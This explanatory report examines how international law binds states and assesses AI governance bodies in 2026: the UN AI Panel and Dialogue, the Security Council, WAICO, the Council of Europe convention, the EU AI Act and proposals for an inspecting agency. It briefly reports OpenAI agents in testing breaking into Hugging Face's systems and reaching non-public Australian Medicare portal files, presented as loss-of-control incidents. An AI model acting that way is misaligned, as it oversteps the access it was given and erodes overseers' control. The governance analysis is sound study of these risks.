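# International law as a limit on competition between states over AI, and the lack of a strong global AI institution

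## How international law binds states, and what makes an institution strong

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another, on matters such as war, trade, diplomatic immunity and international mail. Governments now compete to build and control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many people ask whether international law could limit this competition, as treaties have limited some weapons. No international body has the job of inspecting AI developers or penalising a state for what its developers build. Whether such a body could work depends on the older question of how law binds states when no authority above them can enforce it.

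### Treaties, custom and consent

A treaty is an agreement between states that they intend to be legally binding. The basic rule of treaties is *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept." Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) explain in *The Concept of Legalization* that this rule requires a government to perform the agreement in good faith, and that neither a change in its preferences nor its own domestic law excuses it from doing so.

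International law does release states from their obligations in some cases. It recognises defences such as necessity, and an agreement may lose its force if important conditions change materially. Many treaties also allow withdrawal. Most arms control agreements copy a clause from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

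Custom binds states without a treaty. It arises when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. States protected one another's envoys for centuries before they wrote the rules down in the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is part of the law. The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, expressly declined to make it legally binding but still expected one another to honour it. States break norms fairly often, and a breach alone does not show that the norm has weakened.

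Treaties and custom both rest on the consent of states. No world parliament can legislate for a state that refuses. A treaty binds the states that join it, and custom grows out of what states do. The exception is a small class of rules, known as *jus cogens*, that hold even where states agree to set them aside. An AI treaty would therefore not limit the United States or China unless that country joined it.

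No world police force enforces international law. A state that breaks a legal rule owes reparation to the state it has injured, which may mean restoring what it took, paying money or apologising. If it refuses, the injured state mostly has to respond on its own, for example by suspending foreign aid or withdrawing trade concessions of equal value. The response must be proportionate and stay within the limits on the use of force. This system is weak by the standards of a national court, but that does not settle whether the law matters. Abbott and colleagues point out that much domestic law is not closely tied to enforcement either, and that states also keep rules for other reasons, including reciprocity and the wish to look trustworthy.

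### The ban on force and the veto

The Security Council is the nearest thing to a central authority, and it takes its powers from the Charter of the United Nations (1945). The system's most important rule is Article 2(4) of the Charter, which forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence.

Article 51 contains the exception, which allows a state to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council. Lawyers disagree about how far the exception covers attacks that have not yet happened. A rival's AI project, however alarming, is not an armed attack on the article's plain wording, so a government that bombed a foreign data centre to stop one would struggle to justify the strike under Article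 51.

The UN Charter gives the Council extensive powers. Under Article 25, all members agree to carry out its decisions. The Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists (Article 39) and can then order economic sanctions and the cutting of communications (Article 41) or take military action (Article 42). It has no army of its own. Members never concluded the agreements to provide forces that Article 43 envisaged, so the Council relies on states that volunteer. Even so, it has made substantial use of its powers. It required Iraq to accept inspections, destroy weapons and pay compensation, which are among the least voluntary obligations in international law.

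The UN Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and ten serve two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, including the "concurring votes of the permanent members", so any permanent member can veto it by voting against. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

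States cannot avoid the veto by going to the UN's other organs. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only make recommendations on peace and security. If a state ignores a judgment against it at the International Court of Justice, the winning state can turn to the Security Council under Article 94 of the UN Charter, but a permanent member can veto enforcement there.

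Article 39 of the UN Charter does not limit the Security Council to military threats. The Council could in principle declare an AI project a threat to the peace and order a state to open its data centres. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which are both permanent members and can veto such an order. The Council therefore cannot compel the two states that proposals for AI limits most need to bind.

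### Obligation, precision and delegation

International agreements differ enormously in strength, and "binding or not" is too crude a way to sort them. Abbott and colleagues use three measures:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states, so that others can judge their conduct under international law.
- Precision is the degree to which a rule states unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids.
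- Delegation is the degree to which states have handed authority to a third party, such as a court or an agency, that interprets, monitors or enforces the rule.

International agreements vary in how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they delegate, and each can vary independently of the others. The 1963 test ban is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority, leaving the parties to monitor one another's compliance. The Helsinki Final Act was moderately precise but not binding. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three.

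Precise rules are harder to dispute than vague ones. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour leaves little to argue about, but a court has to decide what counts as reckless driving. National legal systems can use vague standards because they have courts to interpret them. Often no court has authority over a dispute between states, and the government whose conduct is in question then usually interprets the rule for itself. For example, Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons commits the parties to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, a standard so vague that it is very hard to show that any party has broken it.

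States can delegate different amounts of authority to an international body. A body with the least authority only gives states a place to negotiate. One with more can monitor them and publish its findings, or mediate between them. Those with the most are courts that issue binding rulings and agencies that issue binding regulations and enforce them centrally. Precise rules can limit delegation, as *The Concept of International Delegation* argues in general terms. When states negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in Rome in 1998, the United States pressed for exact definitions of every crime because they would leave judges less discretion.

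Agreements can also become stronger over time. States first agreed to protect the ozone layer in 1985, in a convention that was binding but mostly general. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise and detailed rules, and they later created a procedure for dealing with states that didn't meet them. Not every agreement changes this way. The whaling regime, another of the article's cases, kept roughly the same legal strength throughout.

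### Five questions to ask of any institution

The three measures describe rules, but institutions are easier to compare when the measures are turned into questions about powers. Obligation leads to one question and delegation to four, because a third party can hold quite different kinds of authority.

1. Can the body bind states, or can it only recommend?
2. Can it demand information from them?
3. Can it inspect, so that it need not rely on what they choose to report?
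4. Can it rule on whether a state has broken a rule?
5. Can it bring about penalties, either directly or by authorising other states to impose them?

There is no separate question about precision because the others depend on it. Inspectors can't measure compliance with a rule, and judges can't decide whether someone has broken it, unless the rule is precise enough. An "empowered institution" is an international body that can do most of the five things.

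The five questions cover only formal powers, so powerful states might still ignore a body that passes all of them. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition, because including it would make it impossible to ask whether stronger law produces more compliance.

### The questions applied to the post

The Universal Postal Union (UPU) is a useful practice case because hardly anyone has strong feelings about it. It goes back to the Treaty of Berne of 1874, which came into force in July 1875, according to the UPU's *Constitution & General Regulations*. Its members form a single postal territory, in which each must carry other members' mail in transit as it carries its own.

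International law can bind states. Article 21 of the *1874 Constitution of the Universal Postal Union* (Centre for International Law, 2026) makes the general regulations and the main postal convention binding on every member. An elected council of member countries writes the detailed rules, so states have handed over some law-making. Any member may leave on one year's notice.

The Universal Postal Union is weaker on information. Under Article 133 of its General Regulations, the permanent office in Berne collects and publishes postal information and sends out inquiries on members' behalf, but the article gives it no power to compel an answer. The tasks listed there also do not include inspecting sorting offices. The Union hardly needs inspectors for its central purpose, because people waiting for letters notice when a country stops delivering foreign mail.

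The UPU does much better on rulings. Disputes over its rules go to arbitration. A member cannot avoid this by stalling, because if it fails to appoint an arbitrator within three months, the Berne office can appoint one on request. The decision is binding and cannot be appealed.

The Universal Postal Union (UPU) has modest penalties for its members. A member that falls far enough behind on its dues, and will not agree to a repayment plan or keep to one, automatically loses its vote. The postal convention also gave members the right to cut off postal service themselves with a country that violated freedom of transit (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2012). The Union's power to expel a member is less clear. When the UPU's congress resolved in 1984 to exclude South Africa, West Germany condemned apartheid but objected in a declaration that the constitution had no provision for excluding a member (Reagan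 Library, 2022).

The Universal Postal Union (UPU) clearly passes the tests on binding and ruling but only partly passes the one on penalties, so it falls a little short of an empowered institution. International mail still gets delivered because postal rules nearly enforce themselves. A country that wants its own letters delivered abroad has a strong reason to deliver letters from other countries.

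Members' consent limits what even the Universal Postal Union (UPU) can do. In October 2018 the United States sent a letter of withdrawal over the fees that postal services pay one another for delivering small packets from abroad, but said it would stay if members found a solution. Members agreed on one by acclamation in September 2019, according to the UPU's *UPU member countries reach unanimous agreement on postal remuneration rates*. Under the terms described in the UPU's *UPU third Extraordinary Congress wraps with strong solidarity message*, qualifying countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post could set their own rates from July 2020, with thresholds to protect low-volume developing countries. This was probably both a large state getting its way by threatening to leave and an institution keeping that state in by changing its rules in an orderly way.

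### Frontier models, compute and the stakes

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by feeding vast quantities of text and other data through a network and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, until it performs well. Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments in the data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take roughly 475 years to do this, while ten thousand such chips would take about two and a half weeks. That is why frontier training happens in huge data centres full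 of specialised chips, and why so many proposed limits apply to compute. A ceiling on the FLOP in a training run is a more precise rule than a promise to develop AI responsibly, which is open to interpretation in the way a ban on reckless driving is.

Governments want AI models for military and economic uses. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can find them in an enemy's, and a model that speeds up research can speed up weapons research. The economic uses are at least as broad, and a government that falls behind fears having to depend on a rival for both. A state might therefore gain a great deal by secretly breaking a limit on AI, a temptation that postal rules don't create. The public also wouldn't notice the breach as it would notice missing mail.

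Some people think only an international body with inspectors and penalties can contain the competition, and they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as evidence that states will accept one. Others reply that powerful states would obey such a body only while it suited them. They would rely instead on national control, deterrence and bargains between great powers, or on existing agencies and wider access to AI.

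## The international AI bodies that exist in 2026 and what each may do

None of the international bodies that deal with AI in 2026 works like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments created most of them to study or discuss the technology. In principle, the UN Security Council could do much more. The European Union (EU) can fine a developer heavily, but only for breaking the rules of its own market.

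### The UN AI Panel and the UN AI Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies on 26 August 2025 in one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) reports on the evidence about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN AI Dialogue) is a recurring meeting where governments, companies and others discuss how to respond. The resolution confines both to non-military AI, so neither may address the weapons programmes that drive part of the competition between states.

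The Panel has forty members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's forty choices in February 2026. The United States had asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, according to LatestLY's *UN chief says newly appointed AI panel to provide insights*. The members then elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The Panel can publish without the UN's approval, which gives it more freedom than the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line.

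The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the Panel's evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

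In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on a single incident. That summer, while OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), the agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, stopping the breach gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

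The Panel's powers probably go little further than that brief. Its task under the resolution is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and no clause obliges a state or a company to answer its questions. This is a handicap because companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own models, according to UN India's *AI explained*. The Panel can criticise the evidence they publish, but it can't make them publish more.

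The UN AI Dialogue meets for at most two days a year. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues found that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This is some evidence that many governments care more about getting AI than about restraining those who build it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes the Dialogue will become a regulator.

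The Geneva meeting ended in a summary written by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the next session, in New York in May 2027, have a harder task. They must consult governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement from 2024. The General Assembly may also use that review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution provides for a Dialogue every year but specifies venues only for 2026 and 2027. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the Dialogue's current mandate covered only one more session.

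UN officials are trying to build support before then. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. In November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The framework could be a treaty or just another declaration. For now the answer to all five questions is no for both bodies, and the UN acknowledges this. Its web page describes the Dialogue as "not a regulatory or enforcement body" and rules out any power for the Panel to set or enforce rules.

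### The Security Council

The Security Council held formal meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains. France held the Council's presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting.

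According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke, and Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked governments for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards and an international system for reporting serious incidents. The United States opposed any global regulator.

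The meeting matters mainly because of an argument over whether AI could count as a threat to the peace, which the Council must find before it can use its strongest powers. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it spreads cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, a European diplomat went further, saying that losing control of an AI in ways that affect international security fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". If enough members accepted this view, the Council could use its strongest powers on an AI project.

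The UN Security Council is still a long way from acting against an AI project. Its meeting on AI was a briefing, where guests speak and members state their positions, and it created no new obligations for any state. Because of the veto, the Council could realistically act only against a project in a country that no permanent member wanted to protect.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

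China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later (千龙网, 2026, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*).

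A signature usually shows only that a state intends to join, and the state becomes bound when it ratifies. China was the first member to ratify, in early November. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to the foreign ministry briefing in 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The ministry's spokesman was still describing preparations to get the organisation into operation, so at the end of 2026 WAICO has a signed agreement but little else in place.

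WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an aim. In November the foreign ministry's spokesman said that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

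These are the aims of a development organisation. Xinhua's account of the agreement includes no power to demand information, inspect developers, rule on breaches or impose penalties, and China would probably have announced such powers if 28 other governments had agreed to them. Unlike the UN AI Panel and Dialogue, WAICO is based on a treaty, and its members could add stronger rules later, as states did to protect the ozone layer. Even then, the rules would apply to Chinese developers but not American ones, because the United States hasn't joined.

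### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. It negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The United Kingdom, the EU and the United States were among the first to sign it, in September 2024. Unlike the UN's AI resolutions, the convention is meant to bind the states that ratify it, once five have done so.

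The convention binds its parties rather loosely. They must ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can choose which legislative, administrative or other measures to use, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer who contributed to the drafting for civil society groups, complained that negotiators had "watered down" the text into a broad set of principles. Parties can also decide whether to apply the convention's main duties directly to private companies or address the risks from companies another way.

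Article 3 contains the exemptions that matter most for competition between states. It excludes national defence from the convention and lets a party exempt AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. In practice each government decides for itself whether an activity qualifies for this second exemption, because the convention has no court or inspectorate to review the decision.

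The exemption does not cover everything a frontier developer does. A chatbot that helps with tax returns is not a national security activity just because a spy agency uses a similar model. But governments increasingly treat frontier models as security matters. Tanner and colleagues describe a US executive order of June 2026 that set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and gave the National Security Agency a leading role in it. A state that wanted to keep its most capable models outside the convention could argue that they are national security matters.

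Parties to the convention meet in a conference and must report to it on what they have done, first within two years of joining and then periodically. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means that they agree on. The convention is binding on them, but it gives no one the power to inspect them, issue rulings or impose penalties.

### Institutes, reports and summits

National institutes do most government testing of AI models. Britain set up the first one in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ten members, including Australia, Britain, the EU, Japan and the United States, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The network lets their staff compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but it has no authority over its members or developers.

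The institutes have access to some models before release, which no international inspector has. CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The US executive order also created a framework under which developers can give the federal government up to 30 days of access before a release, but it states that it creates no mandatory licensing or permit requirement. This access depends on the developer's willingness to give it. An institute also works for its own government, so a foreign state has no right to see what it finds.

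The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, runs a voluntary reporting scheme for the G7. The scheme grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 and which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies answer questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers, but no inspectors visit companies to check them. The G7 updated the scheme in May 2026, but according to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later did not mention the process, which may be a sign of weak political support.

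Technical standards bodies have a similar limit. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is developing standards for identifying and suspending AI agents. These can define what evidence an agent must leave behind, but governments have to decide who must follow them and what happens to those who don't, according to Biometric Update.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. By the time India hosted the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, its title had changed from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact", reflecting the agenda's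 move towards economic benefits.

The summits have still been useful. Bletchley led to a regular scientific report on AI safety under Bengio. He was in New Delhi to discuss the latest edition with ministers and the director of Britain's institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The next summit is in Geneva in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But a summit has no staff between meetings and no way to follow up on a broken promise, so the answer to all five questions is no.

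### The European Union as a contrast

The EU shows what an empowered institution for AI looks like within a region. Its AI Act is binding law in 27 countries, and a company that wants to sell there must follow it wherever it has its headquarters. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Its enforcement powers over the providers of these models began to apply in August 2026:

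- It can demand documents and information from a provider (Article 91).
- It can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and can request access to the source code (Article 92).
- It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93).
- It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

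A developer with a turnover of €50 billion would therefore risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion. It could ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine.

These powers exist because EU members had already spent decades handing authority to common institutions, which members of a new global body would not have done. The powers are also limited, because the AI Act does not apply to military, defence or national security uses, or to research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. A developer that dislikes the rules can also keep its model out of Europe. The Commission can make this expensive, but it can't stop a company in California or Hangzhou from training the model and using it at home.

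European governments can also weaken the rules themselves. In 2026 the EU delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. The delay was lawful because it went through the EU's own legislative process, but it suggests that even a strong regulator feels pressure when others are moving faster.

In the table, "Veto" means the Security Council has the power but any permanent member can block its use.

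| Body | Can it bind states? | Can it demand information? | Can it inspect? | Can it rule on breaches? | Can it bring about penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | No | No | No | No | No |
| UN AI Dialogue | No | No | No | No | No |
| Security Council | Yes, veto | Yes, veto | Yes, veto | Yes, veto | Yes, veto |
| WAICO | Members that ratify, to an unclear extent | No power announced | No power announced | No power announced | No power announced |
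| Council of Europe convention | Yes, parties only | Periodic reports from parties | No | No | No |
| Network of institutes | No | No | No, but some members test models by agreement | No | No |
| OECD and G7 reporting | No | No, companies volunteer it | No | No | No |
| AI summits | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU | Yes, its members | Yes, from providers in its market | Yes, by testing models | Yes | Yes, fines and exclusion from its market |

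### An AI agent on an Australian government portal

On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, the Center on International Cooperation notes. The agent had reached non-public files on the statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Like the Hugging Face breach, this happened during testing, before the system's release to customers. A government review later found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update.

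The damage was apparently small, but Australia had good reason to want OpenAI's full records, if only to learn whether other agents had done the same thing elsewhere. If OpenAI had refused to hand them over, Australia would have had few places to seek help.

Australia could have taken the case to the Security Council. Any UN member can bring a situation there under Article 35 of the UN Charter, and the Council can investigate under Article 34 whether it is likely to endanger peace. Australia would have needed nine votes and no veto to get an investigation. If the case counted as a dispute between Australia and the United States, the United States should in theory have abstained from that vote, but permanent members have rarely followed that rule. To compel access to OpenAI's records, the Council would have had to find something like a threat to the peace, which would be hard to justify over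 files on a statistics portal, and the United States could have vetoed the order.

The UN AI Panel could have written a brief about the incident, as it did about Hugging Face, but only from evidence others were willing to share. Australia could have raised the matter at the UN AI Dialogue, whose next session was eight months away. WAICO was not yet operating, and the United States had not joined it. The G7 scheme would have let OpenAI describe its safety practices in its own words.

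The Council of Europe's convention generally excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that gets into a health agency's files might well fall under this exception. The convention still wouldn't have helped Australia much. The United States signed it in 2024, but a signature alone does not oblige it to carry out the terms, and even full parties can only discuss one another's conduct.

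The network of institutes might have been the quickest way to get technical facts, since Australia belongs to it and CAISI has an agreement with OpenAI. An Australian official could have asked an American colleague for help. CAISI had no duty to reply, but it could have shared whatever Washington and OpenAI were willing to release.

Even the European Commission could not have acted on Australia's behalf, because the AI Act protects the EU's market. If the agent had entered a French or German portal instead, OpenAI could have argued that the Act does not cover testing before a model goes on sale. The Commission could still have demanded information about the models that OpenAI already sells in Europe, and a threat to those sales would have given the company a strong reason to cooperate.

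Australia also could not have sued OpenAI at the International Court of Justice, which hears cases only between states. It could have tried to sue the United States for failing to control a company on US territory, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so the case would probably have required its consent.

Australia's better options lay outside the AI bodies. Its police could have investigated the access as a possible crime and asked for evidence under the country's mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States. Its government could also have refused to buy OpenAI's products until it got answers. But police requests depend on American cooperation, and a boycott works only if OpenAI cares enough about the Australian market. Albanese had signed the Call for Control two days before his disclosure. Finland and Norway launched the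 call to ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards for frontier AI models and enable verification.

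## The case for an international AI agency with inspectors

Supporters of an international AI agency want a body that could have helped Australia in September 2026 by demanding OpenAI's records and sending inspectors to check them. Many cite the IAEA and its nuclear inspectors as a model. They agree much less about what an AI agency should limit. Some want it to test models before release, while others want it to stop everyone from building more capable ones.

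### Why supporters think states cannot act alone

AI can do harm a long way from the people who built it. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave this as his reason for signing the Call for Control, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*: "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation". Singapore can test every model sold there, but not one that is still in a Californian laboratory, and both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches happened during testing. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, thought an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Barbados could hardly force a laboratory to pay without help from other countries.

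Competition makes the problem worse, because a state that slows down alone may fall behind. Suppose the United States and China would each like to test a new model for six more months before using it. Neither can see whether the other is waiting, and a rival that spends those months training something better could gain a military and economic lead. So both hurry, though both would rather wait. Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "a race to the bottom on AI safety" and said that national action was essential but global coordination was also indispensable.

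If each government is willing to wait as long as the other does, inspectors could end this deadlock by credibly reporting that both are waiting. But reports alone won't stop a government that would rather cheat while the other waits. That government has to expect a penalty larger than its gain from cheating, so the agency would need penalties as well as inspectors.

Supporters also doubt that companies can police themselves, and some company heads agree. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the G7 leaders in June 2026, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, drew a comparison with the arms industry. He told a Norwegian news agency that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products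 (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

The argument doesn't depend on Altman's sincerity. A developer that pauses for safety risks losing customers and investors to one that doesn't, so even a well-meaning developer is under pressure to take less care over safety. A company that asks for regulation may still have selfish reasons, since an established firm can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a smaller competitor.

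Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks an agency is the wrong remedy. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He says the EU and the US government could act today by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by threatening executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. This is a strong point about companies, though governments could enforce these laws and negotiate an agreement at the same time. It is much weaker on competition between states, because domestic law restrains a company only if its government wants to use it, and a government that is racing a rival may not.

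### Who supports an agency at the end of 2026

The most prominent support comes from *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. In it, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission ask companies to develop safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

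The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, so one more country had apparently joined. The statement is still open to others.

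Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the statement itself is more modest. An institution that "enables" verification might leave the checking to someone else. The statement also doesn't mention rulings or penalties, or say who would make the tests mandatory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it isn't binding and doesn't define the thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate almost all the important terms.

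The Call also places little burden on its signatories. According to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, an account of a Wall Street Journal investigation, the governments pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly represent countries that use AI but do not host the leading developers. Inspections are easier for them to accept because most would take place in other countries. Even so, the leaders agreed quickly, which suggests real concern. Støre said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, texted back within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*).

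Guterres has gone further than the Call in one respect, by setting a deadline. When he opened a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked for a framework within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). By the end of the day, he and Mottley had made a softer request, that states "begin discussions" on a framework (RTTNews, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

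The framework might not involve an agency. Berliner Zeitung reports that Guterres wants independent tests of advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents, but would link national approaches rather than impose a single one. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he wants countries to use common terms and produce comparable assessments. Berliner Zeitung calls the closing declaration a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

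The next day Guterres took the idea to the Security Council and argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

The candidates to succeed him disagreed about the nuclear comparison. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, said that the world should regulate AI like nuclear weapons, and that this would require an agreement between the United States and China (Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026)). Rafael Grossi, another candidate and the head of the IAEA, was more doubtful. He said in a July debate that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" made an IAEA for AI difficult, according to Legit.ng's *UN secretary-general race*.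 He preferred a platform where governments and others could agree on rules of behaviour.

In September 2025, more than 200 experts outside government, including former leaders and Nobel laureates, signed an open letter asking governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 (Semafor, *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*, 2025). With only weeks left, governments have not agreed on any red lines.

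### Inspectors for the largest projects

The political statements leave most of the design open, but researchers and companies have proposed details since 2023. The best-known proposal is *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), a short essay by three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than even the general-purpose systems they expected to come before it.

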